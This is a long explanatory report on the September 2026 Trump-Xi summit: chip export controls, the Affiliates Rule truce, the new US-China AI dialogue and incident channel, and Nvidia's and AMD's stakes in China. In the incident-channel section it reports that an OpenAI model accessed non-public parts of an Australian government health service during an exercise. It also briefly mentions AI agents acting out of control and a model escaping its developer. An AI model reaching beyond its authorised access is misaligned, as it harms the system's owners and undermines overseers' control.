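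The announcements are much better evidence that the two sides agreed no change. Raising the performance limits would have required BIS to publish a new rule, and Beijing would have had every reason to advertise such a concession. The press coverage supports this reading:

- Kok and Lim (2026), in *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win*, wrote that the United States did not raise the prospect of easing the chip controls, "another sore point for Beijing".
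- The introduction to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a discussion among China specialists, lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved.
- David Sacks, an Asia specialist who shares his name with Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026) that the leaders had reached no consensus on any major geopolitical dispute between them.

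A secret promise to loosen the rules is possible but unlikely. Caputo and Curi reported that by 11 November officials were arguing over whether to restrict Nvidia's sales further. A private understanding that Washington would hold off on new restrictions for a while is harder to rule out, because in the first weeks after the summit it would have looked the same as ordinary delay.

The existing export controls have no end date, so they stayed in force without a decision at the summit. The day after the meeting, Greer still described the best chips as products that need a licence.

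Chip export controls may come up again. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), the short truce extension appeared to defer several central questions, including technology restrictions, to the next round of negotiations. That is somewhat at odds with Greer's description of chips as crown jewels, though "technology restrictions" also covers the blacklists.

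### How the earlier summits compare

Much of the reporting that the leaders did not discuss chips is about their Beijing summit in May 2026. Greer was again the main source, and he went further than he did in September. He told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. In the same interview he made the weaker claim that the controls were "not a major topic", which leaves open the possibility that they were discussed briefly.

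Trump then contradicted him. As he left Beijing on 15 May, he first told reporters that the issue "didn't come up" and that China had not approved purchases of the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. He then said that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes the mixed message to Washington's conflicting wishes to keep its technological lead and to sell to foreign markets.

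Greer may simply have been talking about the export controls, which are US rules, while Trump was talking about the H200, which Washington already allowed China to buy under licence. The two leaders could have discussed why China wasn't buying the chip without discussing whether to change the rules. Greer told Bloomberg that importing the H200 would be a "sovereign decision" for China.

The Commerce Department also cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200 chips around the time of the Beijing meeting, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. Each company could buy up to 75,000, so the licences covered at most about 750,000 chips. The Next Web notes that the department had been able to grant them since the policy change in January. The timing suggests that the licences were a gesture towards Beijing, but does not prove that Xi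 asked for one.

There was less doubt that chips had come up at the Busan summit in October 2025, because Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed China's access to Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025).

| Summit | What American officials said about chips | American action on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Trump said he had discussed Nvidia chips with Xi | Trump announced H200 sales less than six weeks later |
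| Beijing, May 2026 | Greer said nobody had discussed chip controls; Trump said the issue had not come up, then that it had | Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese buyers of the H200 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Greer said the trade talks were "not really" covering licensed chips | No easing announced at the summit |

The published results of the Busan and Beijing meetings were a poor guide to what Washington was about to do on chips. The May episode is also a reason for caution about Greer's September interview. Trump at least partly contradicted Greer's flat denial about the leaders' meeting in May, and Greer's September statement was softer and concerned a different set of talks.

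### The export control that was part of the deal

Greer's remark about chips did not apply to every export control. The Affiliates Rule, which covers subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, had been part of the trade truce from the start. The United States suspended the rule for one year, and in exchange China agreed to suspend the rare-earth controls it had announced on 9 October 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the suspension one of the administration's key concessions.

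Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned companies in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted. Bessent announced the truce extension on 23 September, but this did not by itself change the rule's return date, so for about six weeks exporters had a political promise without a legal text to back it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The background section of its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for this and does not mention the truce. The connection is still clear, because the truce ends on the same date and Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the two extensions as related.

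The two governments also acted at almost the same time. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that their officials held a video call on Friday 6 November, and that on Monday China announced its own extensions as Washington prolonged the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and of its measures against Chinese shipping. China's Commerce Ministry said it was carrying out the consensus reached at the September trade talks, according to *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (Global Times, 2026).

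China's side of the exchange also included export controls. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. For two months from 10 November, Chinese exporters can apply for licences to supply these organisations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). On 24 November the ministry extended another suspension, covering part of its controls on dual-use exports to the United States, to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026), 17 days after the truce ends.

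So the two governments were willing to trade some export controls, but not the American limits on advanced chips. Critics of the administration tend to blur this distinction. Several Democratic senators argued that by suspending the Affiliates Rule, Trump had given up BIS's ability to enforce controls on key technologies, "including American-made advanced AI chips", according to *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Senator Wyden's office.

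The Affiliates Rule matters more for less powerful products than for Blackwell chips. A blacklisted Chinese company may wholly own a subsidiary that is not itself on the list. Selling that subsidiary a Blackwell chip requires a licence whether or not the rule is in force, because every Chinese buyer of the chip needs one, and BIS will presumably refuse. But with the rule suspended, the subsidiary may be able to buy a chip below the performance thresholds without a licence, which its parent could not do.

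The senators' case is stronger on the H200. BIS's case-by-case policy for that chip excludes sales to blacklisted companies, and the Affiliates Rule would probably extend the exclusion to their subsidiaries. While the rule is suspended, a subsidiary has a better chance of getting a licence, although BIS can still refuse.

China reportedly wanted the truce to last until the end of Trump's term in 2029, according to Kok and Lim. If Washington had agreed and the truce had still covered the Affiliates Rule, the rule could have stayed suspended for more than two years. Instead, it will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

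## What did the two governments agree about AI?

Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither arrangement limits what either country may build. By mid-November the governments had not publicly said which incidents the channel would cover or who would staff it.

### From the promise in May to the first session

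The dialogue goes back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent named future talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China. The two governments had last held direct talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

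Explaining why Washington was willing to talk, Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. He said he wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

The AI talks promised in May began four months later, on 20 September, only four days before the summit. Reuters had reported on 21 July that officials planned to meet in September, before Xi's visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and Greer raised AI with He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang as one item in trade talks at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue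 under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent proposed in New York that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*). He presented the proposal as a means of communication rather than a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted.

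Stanciuc also reported that Greer said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from these talks. Greer's CNBC interview had left open whether the equipment controls were excluded. American officials therefore raised AI at the meeting but kept the controls out of it.

### What the governments published

Neither government published the AI terms until Xi's last engagements were over. The White House published them first, in a fact sheet late on 25 September, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They appeared in China's list the next day.

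The White House and Xinhua texts are almost the same, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Each has one sentence establishing the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", one giving a time for the next exchange, and one announcing the incident channel. The White House gave the time as "by November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while Xinhua's list has "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests that both governments count the New York session as the first exchange.

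Neither government has published a longer agreement. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) called the Chinese statement as a whole "light on details". In July, when American critics were accusing Chinese firms of copying US models, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, but the AI passages do not mention it.

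In September, the two governments added two things to their May promise: a month for the next meeting and, more specifically defined, an incident channel. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky after the New York talks that a notification mechanism would set a precedent other countries might follow.

### "Super intelligence" and human control

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence. This is Trump's preferred term. He began using it after complaining on social media that he disliked the word AI, ChinaTechNews reported.

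Some coverage treated the change of name as a settled agreement. The summary of *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says that "Trump and Xi agreed to call AI super intelligence", while CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the claim to the White House. The Chinese text does not support the claim, since it never uses the new term. It calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and refers to AI risks and AI incidents. Xi may have accepted the term politely in conversation, or agreed that Washington could use it in its own documents, but Beijing does not seem to have adopted it.

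The American name could also mislead readers about what the dialogue covers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but the administration uses it for all AI, so the dialogue and the channel can deal with systems already in use.

Xi called for AI to develop under human control, a phrase that does not appear in the AI passage of either government's text. The phrase is broad. Xi may have had runaway AI systems in mind, and he may also have been thinking of the Communist Party's control over information, which Chinese officials fear AI could weaken, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) contrasted Xi's measured tone with Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

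In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The September 2026 texts contain no commitment as definite.

### Who runs the dialogue and the channel

Bessent is the most visible American official in both arrangements. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng led the delegation in New York, but Beijing has not said who will lead the next session.

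| | AI dialogue | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Warn the other government of a serious AI incident |
| American side | Bessent, with Greer at the first session | Bessent proposed it; no operator announced |
| Chinese side | He Lifeng and Li Chenggang at the first session; no later lead announced | No operator announced |
| Date | First session on 20 September; next due in November 2026 | No start date |
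| Published text | Two sentences | One sentence |

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would take part. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her answer suggests that the Foreign Ministry does not run the dialogue, which fits the Commerce Ministry's description of it as part of the trade consultations.

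The drawback is that trade negotiators, though they know each other well and meet often, are not specialists in AI. In July, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommended that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, pointing to the 2024 Geneva meeting, which stalled (MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

### What the two sides want to discuss

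Bessent has described the American agenda twice since the summit. On 3 October he told Axios that the pre-summit talks had covered the risk that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could act out of control, and the risk that terrorists or criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He was especially concerned about Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. He told Brown that these were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, "without guardrails", and that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful" the models were.

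He gave a fuller list on 10 November in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit group. The two governments would compare their methods of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in important decisions, and tell each other quickly about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also covered the speech. The governments made no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

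The US may have little to offer China on testing. Bessent told Axios in October that the government's reviews of American models were voluntary, although it reserved the right to intervene if a company went ahead despite safety concerns. American officials could therefore explain how the reviews work, but could not easily promise Beijing that every new American model would go through one.

Beijing has published no agenda of its own. The nearest thing to one came on 2 October from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time was very short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specific problems in November. The account suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must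 report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. The account also said other countries should have a say in AI governance.

Both sides therefore want rules for reporting incidents, but the Chinese account calls for stricter ones. Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings but has not publicly proposed any consequence for a government that does not report an incident. It is unclear how much of what Yuyuan Tantian wrote reflects an official position and how much is its own suggestion.

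### The unfinished incident channel

The channel was much less developed than the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some commentators compared it. The day after the White House announcement, Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. A week later Bessent was still only planning to propose a notification process, though he thought Beijing would agree to one. On 10 November he said the two countries were establishing a direct way to send warnings.

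The missing definitions matter because an AI incident can look like an attack. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether this was an accident or an American operation. A quick message from Washington could help, but only if American officials knew about the incident, thought it serious enough to report, and could persuade the Chinese that it was an accident.

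According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants a warning and a shared understanding of how to respond to one. He says either government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua lists this separately from the item on AI, and neither government has explained how the two arrangements would work together if an AI system caused a military emergency.

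### Why officials could discuss AI safety without chips

Neither country has to give up computing power to warn the other about an AI incident or to compare methods for testing models. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control, Beijing could tell Washington what had happened and what the model could do, and the United States could still refuse to sell China a Blackwell chip. The two governments would have to negotiate over chip controls only if they tried to limit how large or powerful their models could become.

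MacCarthy and Schonander argued for this separation two months before the summit. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices on shared problems, such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, rather than an arms-control negotiation. They would have excluded export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models from the talks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has also suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could limit even those.

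Earlier AI talks give some support to this approach. At the Geneva meeting in 2024, the Chinese side objected to US export controls, according to an article published by Project Syndicate. An article on China-US Focus, a website that publishes Chinese and American commentary, argues that the two governments' AI talks tend to stall on technology restrictions and sanctions before reaching the risks they share. The governments avoided this twice in 2026, at the September summit and in May, when the leaders revived talks on AI while discussion of chip controls was "notably absent", according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026).

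Leaving the export controls out of the talks suits the United States better than China, because the United States loses nothing and China loses an opportunity to complain about them.

### The case for linking AI safety to chips

The opposing view is that limits on AI would mean little without an agreement on chips. To verify a limit on training, a government would probably have to count the other side's advanced chips or monitor their use. China would also have little reason to accept a limit while Washington restricted China's supply of chips, because the limit could make the American lead permanent.

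Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations comes closest to this position. He thinks Washington should consider loosening its export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact with China, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. In September, Greer ruled out bargaining over the controls, at least in the trade talks.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, criticized a policy memo from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. By his account, the memo paired tougher competition with China with deeper engagement on safety, but did not explain how the safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage. He argued that publicly describing China's progress in AI as dependent on loopholes and "illicit extraction" makes technical discussions of safety harder.

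Chinese commentary somewhat supports Triolo's concern. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected it to tighten its controls further. Bessent's remark in May that the United States was talking only because it was ahead would not have reassured them.

In September, China accepted a dialogue and an incident channel while the chip controls stayed in place, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But neither arrangement restricts a Chinese company or requires Beijing to disclose anything specific, so the agreement is poor evidence that China would accept real limits while the controls remain. Mallaby's claim is about a much more demanding pact, which the two governments have not tried to negotiate.

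Chip smuggling could also discourage full reporting through the channel. A useful incident report might have to include where a model was running and on what hardware. A Chinese company that had trained its model on smuggled Nvidia chips would have good reason to withhold some details from its own government, as would Beijing from Washington.

### Whether the dialogue has met again

By 17 November neither government had announced a date for the session due that month, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. On 24 November Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in which he proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. A caption with the article still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

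The session had therefore probably not taken place by then, in Shenzhen or anywhere else. It is unclear whether officials met in the remaining six days of the month.

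## Why were the heads of Nvidia and AMD at the state dinner?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and AMD's Lisa Su sat at the same table as Trump and Xi on 24 September. The most likely reason is that Trump wanted the heads of America's biggest companies around him, as he had in Beijing in May. Both chipmakers had lost large sales to the export controls and could benefit from a change to them, but neither government announced a chip deal after the dinner.

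### Who came and where they sat

The dinner, in the East Room of the White House, was the second state dinner of Trump's second term. The first was for King Charles, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO to attend Trump dinner for Xi, source says* (2026). Huang's name appeared in the press nine days beforehand. Su confirmed on 23 September that she would go, according to Altus's *Tech giant CEO announces she will attend Trump-Xi state dinner* (2026).

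ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026) reproduces the guest list that the White House released that evening. The chief executives of two other chip companies attended, Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm. So did the heads of several of Nvidia's largest customers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The list also includes the heads of companies outside technology, among them Boeing, ExxonMobil, General Motors, Pfizer and the big Wall Street banks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not attend, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026).

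The same article lists the seating at the leaders' table, anticlockwise from Trump, as Melania Trump, Elon Musk, Su and her husband Daniel Lin, Huang and his wife Lori, Tim Cook, Xi's wife Peng Liyuan, and Xi. Three people sat between Huang and Xi. Vice President JD Vance sat elsewhere, and the article mentions no minister or trade negotiator at the table.

Other outlets agree on who sat there. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), in *川普國宴請習近平！*, identified Huang, Su, Musk and Cook from pictures the White House released, and the Chinese broadcaster Shenzhen TV (2026), in *白宫国宴主桌都有谁？*, named the same four. The exact seating order comes from The News International alone.

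The News International also wrote in its subheading that "AI safety and chip trade dominated the table talk". If true, this would be the best evidence that Trump and Xi discussed chips in Washington, but it is probably a guess based on who the guests were. The article quotes nobody at the table and describes no conversation there. It mentions only one exchange, a chat that someone saw between Altman and Zuckerberg.

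### What the controls had cost Nvidia

China was once one of Nvidia's most important markets. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and the other destinations under the new licence rules had consistently brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $17.1 billion, or 13% of the total, according to its annual report. That figure includes gaming chips and other products as well as AI chips.

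The worst single blow came in April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia's results for that quarter show three effects:

- It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect.
- It could not ship another $2.5 billion.
- It took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and for supplies it had already promised to buy.

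The News International gives the same two loss figures, but they cover only one quarter. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion more in H20 sales the following quarter, for a total of roughly $10.5 billion in lost sales over six months. That total excludes the $4.5 billion charge, which is a cost rather than lost revenue.

Nvidia's forecast in February 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China. The company said Washington had approved small amounts of H200 sales, but that it had not yet earned anything from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. H200 sales in China were still negligible in the second quarter.

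The H200 licences that the Commerce Department granted around the time of the May summit could have been worth far more. Selling all 750,000 chips at an illustrative $25,000 each would have brought in almost $19 billion, more than Nvidia's revenue from China in the year to January 2025.

Huang therefore needed different things from the two presidents. Trump could allow the sale of Blackwell chips, which were still barred. Washington had already granted licences for the H200, but Beijing was holding back purchases, so Xi was more useful to persuade on the H200.

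### What AMD had at stake

AMD is smaller than Nvidia but drew a larger share of its revenue from China. Its annual report for 2024 shows $6.2 billion from China, including Hong Kong, or 24% of the total. Much of this came from processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, which the AI chip controls mostly don't cover, so the percentage overstates how much revenue the controls could cost AMD.

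In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence to export the MI308, AMD's equivalent of the H20. AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million and later estimated that it would lose $1.5 billion in revenue that year. Su said in December 2025 that AMD had obtained licences for some MI308 sales and was prepared to pay the government 15% of the proceeds. The company reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast about $100 million for the next quarter.

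| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the last full year before April 2025 | $17.1 billion (13% of total) | $6.2 billion (24% of total) |
| Chip that needed a licence from April 2025 | H20 | MI308 |
| Charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion | About $800 million |
| Company's estimate of lost sales | About $10.5 billion over two quarters | $1.5 billion in 2025 |
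| More powerful chip eligible for case-by-case licences from January 2026 | H200 | MI325X |
| Forecast for China in early 2026 | No data-centre computing revenue | About $100 million of MI308 sales in the first quarter |

Su had less money at stake at the dinner than Huang. AMD had also continued selling some AI chips in China into 2026, while Nvidia's forecast included no such sales.

### The chipmakers' argument for selling

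Huang's main argument is that the United States should want Chinese developers to use American chips. This argument depends on software as much as hardware. Programmers usually write AI software for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own programming tools, which do not run on Chinese chips such as Huawei's. A developer who switches has to rewrite and retest a lot of code, and may get worse performance for months. As long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, they improve tools and models that work best on American hardware. If they cannot buy American chips, they have to do the same work for a Chinese supplier, which can then sell a better product to the rest of the world.

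Huang made this case to investors in May 2025, saying that half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally". He argued that the controls would determine whose chips China's AI ran on, not whether China had AI.

The Trump administration adopted much of this reasoning when it allowed H200 sales. It did not apply it to Blackwell, although a buyer who can get only an older chip has more reason to look for a Chinese alternative. The administration was trying to sell China enough chips to keep its developers on American tools without letting them catch up.

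Switching costs make Huang's argument plausible where companies choose their own suppliers, but less so where the government discourages them from buying American. The argument also does not show that every extra sale helps the United States, since each chip adds to China's computing power, which is the main objection of those who want tighter controls. Chinese companies that rent Blackwell chips in foreign data centres already use Nvidia's tools, so rentals preserve some of the influence Huang wants to keep, and Nvidia still earns money by selling the chips to the data centre's owner.

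Su has made a similar case more cautiously. She told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that national security had to come first, but that if the rest of the world could not fully adopt American technology, other technologies would replace it. Congress and the industry were then arguing over limits on chip sales to dozens of countries, so she was not arguing specifically for sales to China.

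The public part of the dinner added nothing to this debate. *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass and a long list* (Weissert, 2026) quotes Trump's toast to "prosperity and security for future generations" and his invitation to tour the building site of his new ballroom. Xi said that making America great again and China's national rejuvenation could reinforce each other. The article mentions Huang only for wearing a tuxedo instead of his usual leather jacket.

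### Access without a chip deal

Huang and Su sat at the leaders' table, where they had a chance to speak to both presidents, and their companies' losses gave them a reason to do so. At least one of them probably tried. But the guest list is poor evidence that Trump was preparing a concession on chips.

The guests had conflicting interests in chip exports to China. Nvidia and AMD would gain from selling more chips there, while OpenAI, Google and Meta compete with Chinese AI developers and buy from the same limited supply. Trump also invited dozens of people who had no stake in the issue.

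An invitation did not guarantee business in other industries either. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, attended, but neither government announced a new aircraft order, and the banks got only a vague promise on licences to operate in China.

*Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, predicted only modest results from the summit, such as Chinese orders for fuel and farm products and another promise to act against fentanyl trafficking. It listed technology among the subjects for discussion but did not forecast a chip deal.

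The May summit is the closest comparison. Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing at the last minute. He was part of a delegation of about seventeen prominent business figures, according to The Wire China's *The Chinese Companies That Made the Trump-Xi Dinner Cut* (2026). A Caixin Global (2026) photograph shows him at the welcome ceremony in the row behind the American ministers. Yicai Global's *Top Chinese, US Execs Meet at State Dinner as Trump Visits China* reports that investors watched his visit closely because of the limits on Nvidia's exports.

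Reports document more access for the executives in Beijing than in Washington. In Beijing, they sat in on parts of Trump's meeting with Xi, according to Deseret News (2026), and Huang, Musk and Cook also attended Xi's dinner for Trump (AsiaOne). Nvidia got its H200 licences around that time, but the Commerce Department did not raise the performance limits or allow Blackwell sales.

Trump may have invited the same men again in September, and added Su, because he likes to show off American business leaders at great occasions. He may also have hoped that their presence would encourage Xi to let Chinese companies buy the H200. That would have required no change to American rules, and it would fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint three weeks earlier that Beijing had ignored the offer. That hope is speculation, because no account of what Huang or Su said to Xi has come out.

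## Did China's drive for its own chips take the controls off the agenda?

China's drive for its own chips took the controls only partly off the agenda. By September 2026 Beijing was limiting imports of the H200, so it had little reason to press Washington for more chips of that kind. But Chinese AI companies still wanted American chips, because Chinese factories could not make enough good ones. And because Beijing wanted China to make its own chips, it had a strong reason to seek relief from the US controls on chipmaking equipment and memory.

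### The argument and its supporters

The argument is that Beijing did not ask for relief from the controls because it no longer wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips. There is a good deal of evidence that Chinese leaders wanted less dependence, but very little that this is why they did not ask. The argument also assumes that Xi did not raise the controls in private, which no public account of the talks confirms.

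The clearest arguments that China's drive for its own chips took the controls off the agenda appeared after the Beijing summit in May. On 15 May, the day Trump left Beijing, the research firm Trivium China published *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), which concluded that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for the Chinese government. The firm argued that the controls even help China, because they force Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips while domestic firms gradually close the gap. It said Chinese officials would tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington did not "dramatically escalate them overnight". Five days later MLex made the same point more cautiously, attributing the absence of chips from the May talks "in part" to China's reduced urgency.

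Two specialists took a similar view that month in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that Beijing had slowed earlier H200 purchases while officials debated whether the chip would deepen China's dependence. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that Chinese leaders had put self-reliance first, even though Nvidia's chips would ease a shortage of computing power. He added that the chips come through Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and that this may make buying them even harder for Chinese leaders to accept.

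Commentary written after the September summit gives the argument less support. ChinaFile and the Council on Foreign Relations stressed how much the leaders had left unresolved. Kok and Lim judged that avoiding contentious issues had favoured Beijing. That is compatible with the argument but does not show that Beijing had stopped wanting relief from the controls. Applying the argument to September therefore means extending what analysts wrote about May, which is reasonable because Beijing was still holding back purchases four months later.

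### How Beijing limited H200 imports

By May, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the H200, but they also needed permission from their own government, which was reluctant to give it.

In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had privately told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips for training models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, about a quarter of the 750,000 that Washington had licensed. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models.

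The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James reported that most of the chips the US allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland. He put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, while other reports put it at 75,000.

Chinese customs was another obstacle. Five days before the White House meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that customs was still blocking H200s that Washington had licensed. The headline's claim that no chips had shipped was already out of date after the August deliveries.

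Two people told Reuters for the AsiaOne story that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Another source told Reuters that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months. Small quantities had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Kress, who took over after Jensen Huang resigned earlier in November, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

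These numbers are hard to reconcile. At an illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, but the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion. Most of the Hong Kong chips may not have counted as sales to China by the end of the quarter, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Either way, far fewer chips had reached Chinese companies than Washington had allowed.

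Kress did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark could refer to either government. Beijing's import limits are the more likely cause, because the American licences already existed and chips were piling up at the border. But officials in Washington were arguing that month over whether to restrict Nvidia's sales further.

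Price was probably not the main obstacle. The 25% American tariff made the H200 more expensive, but by the end of October an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of the chips, about three times the price a year earlier. Companies put off by the tariff would hardly have driven the price that high.

China's industry ministry and planning agency did not answer Reuters' questions, and none of these reports cites a published Chinese rule explaining the limits, so Beijing's motives have to be inferred, mostly from what it allowed. It let in some chips for training models, where Chinese products are weakest, and reserved running them for domestic suppliers. This looks like an attempt to protect Chinese chipmakers with the least harm to Chinese AI.

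### What the missing chips were worth

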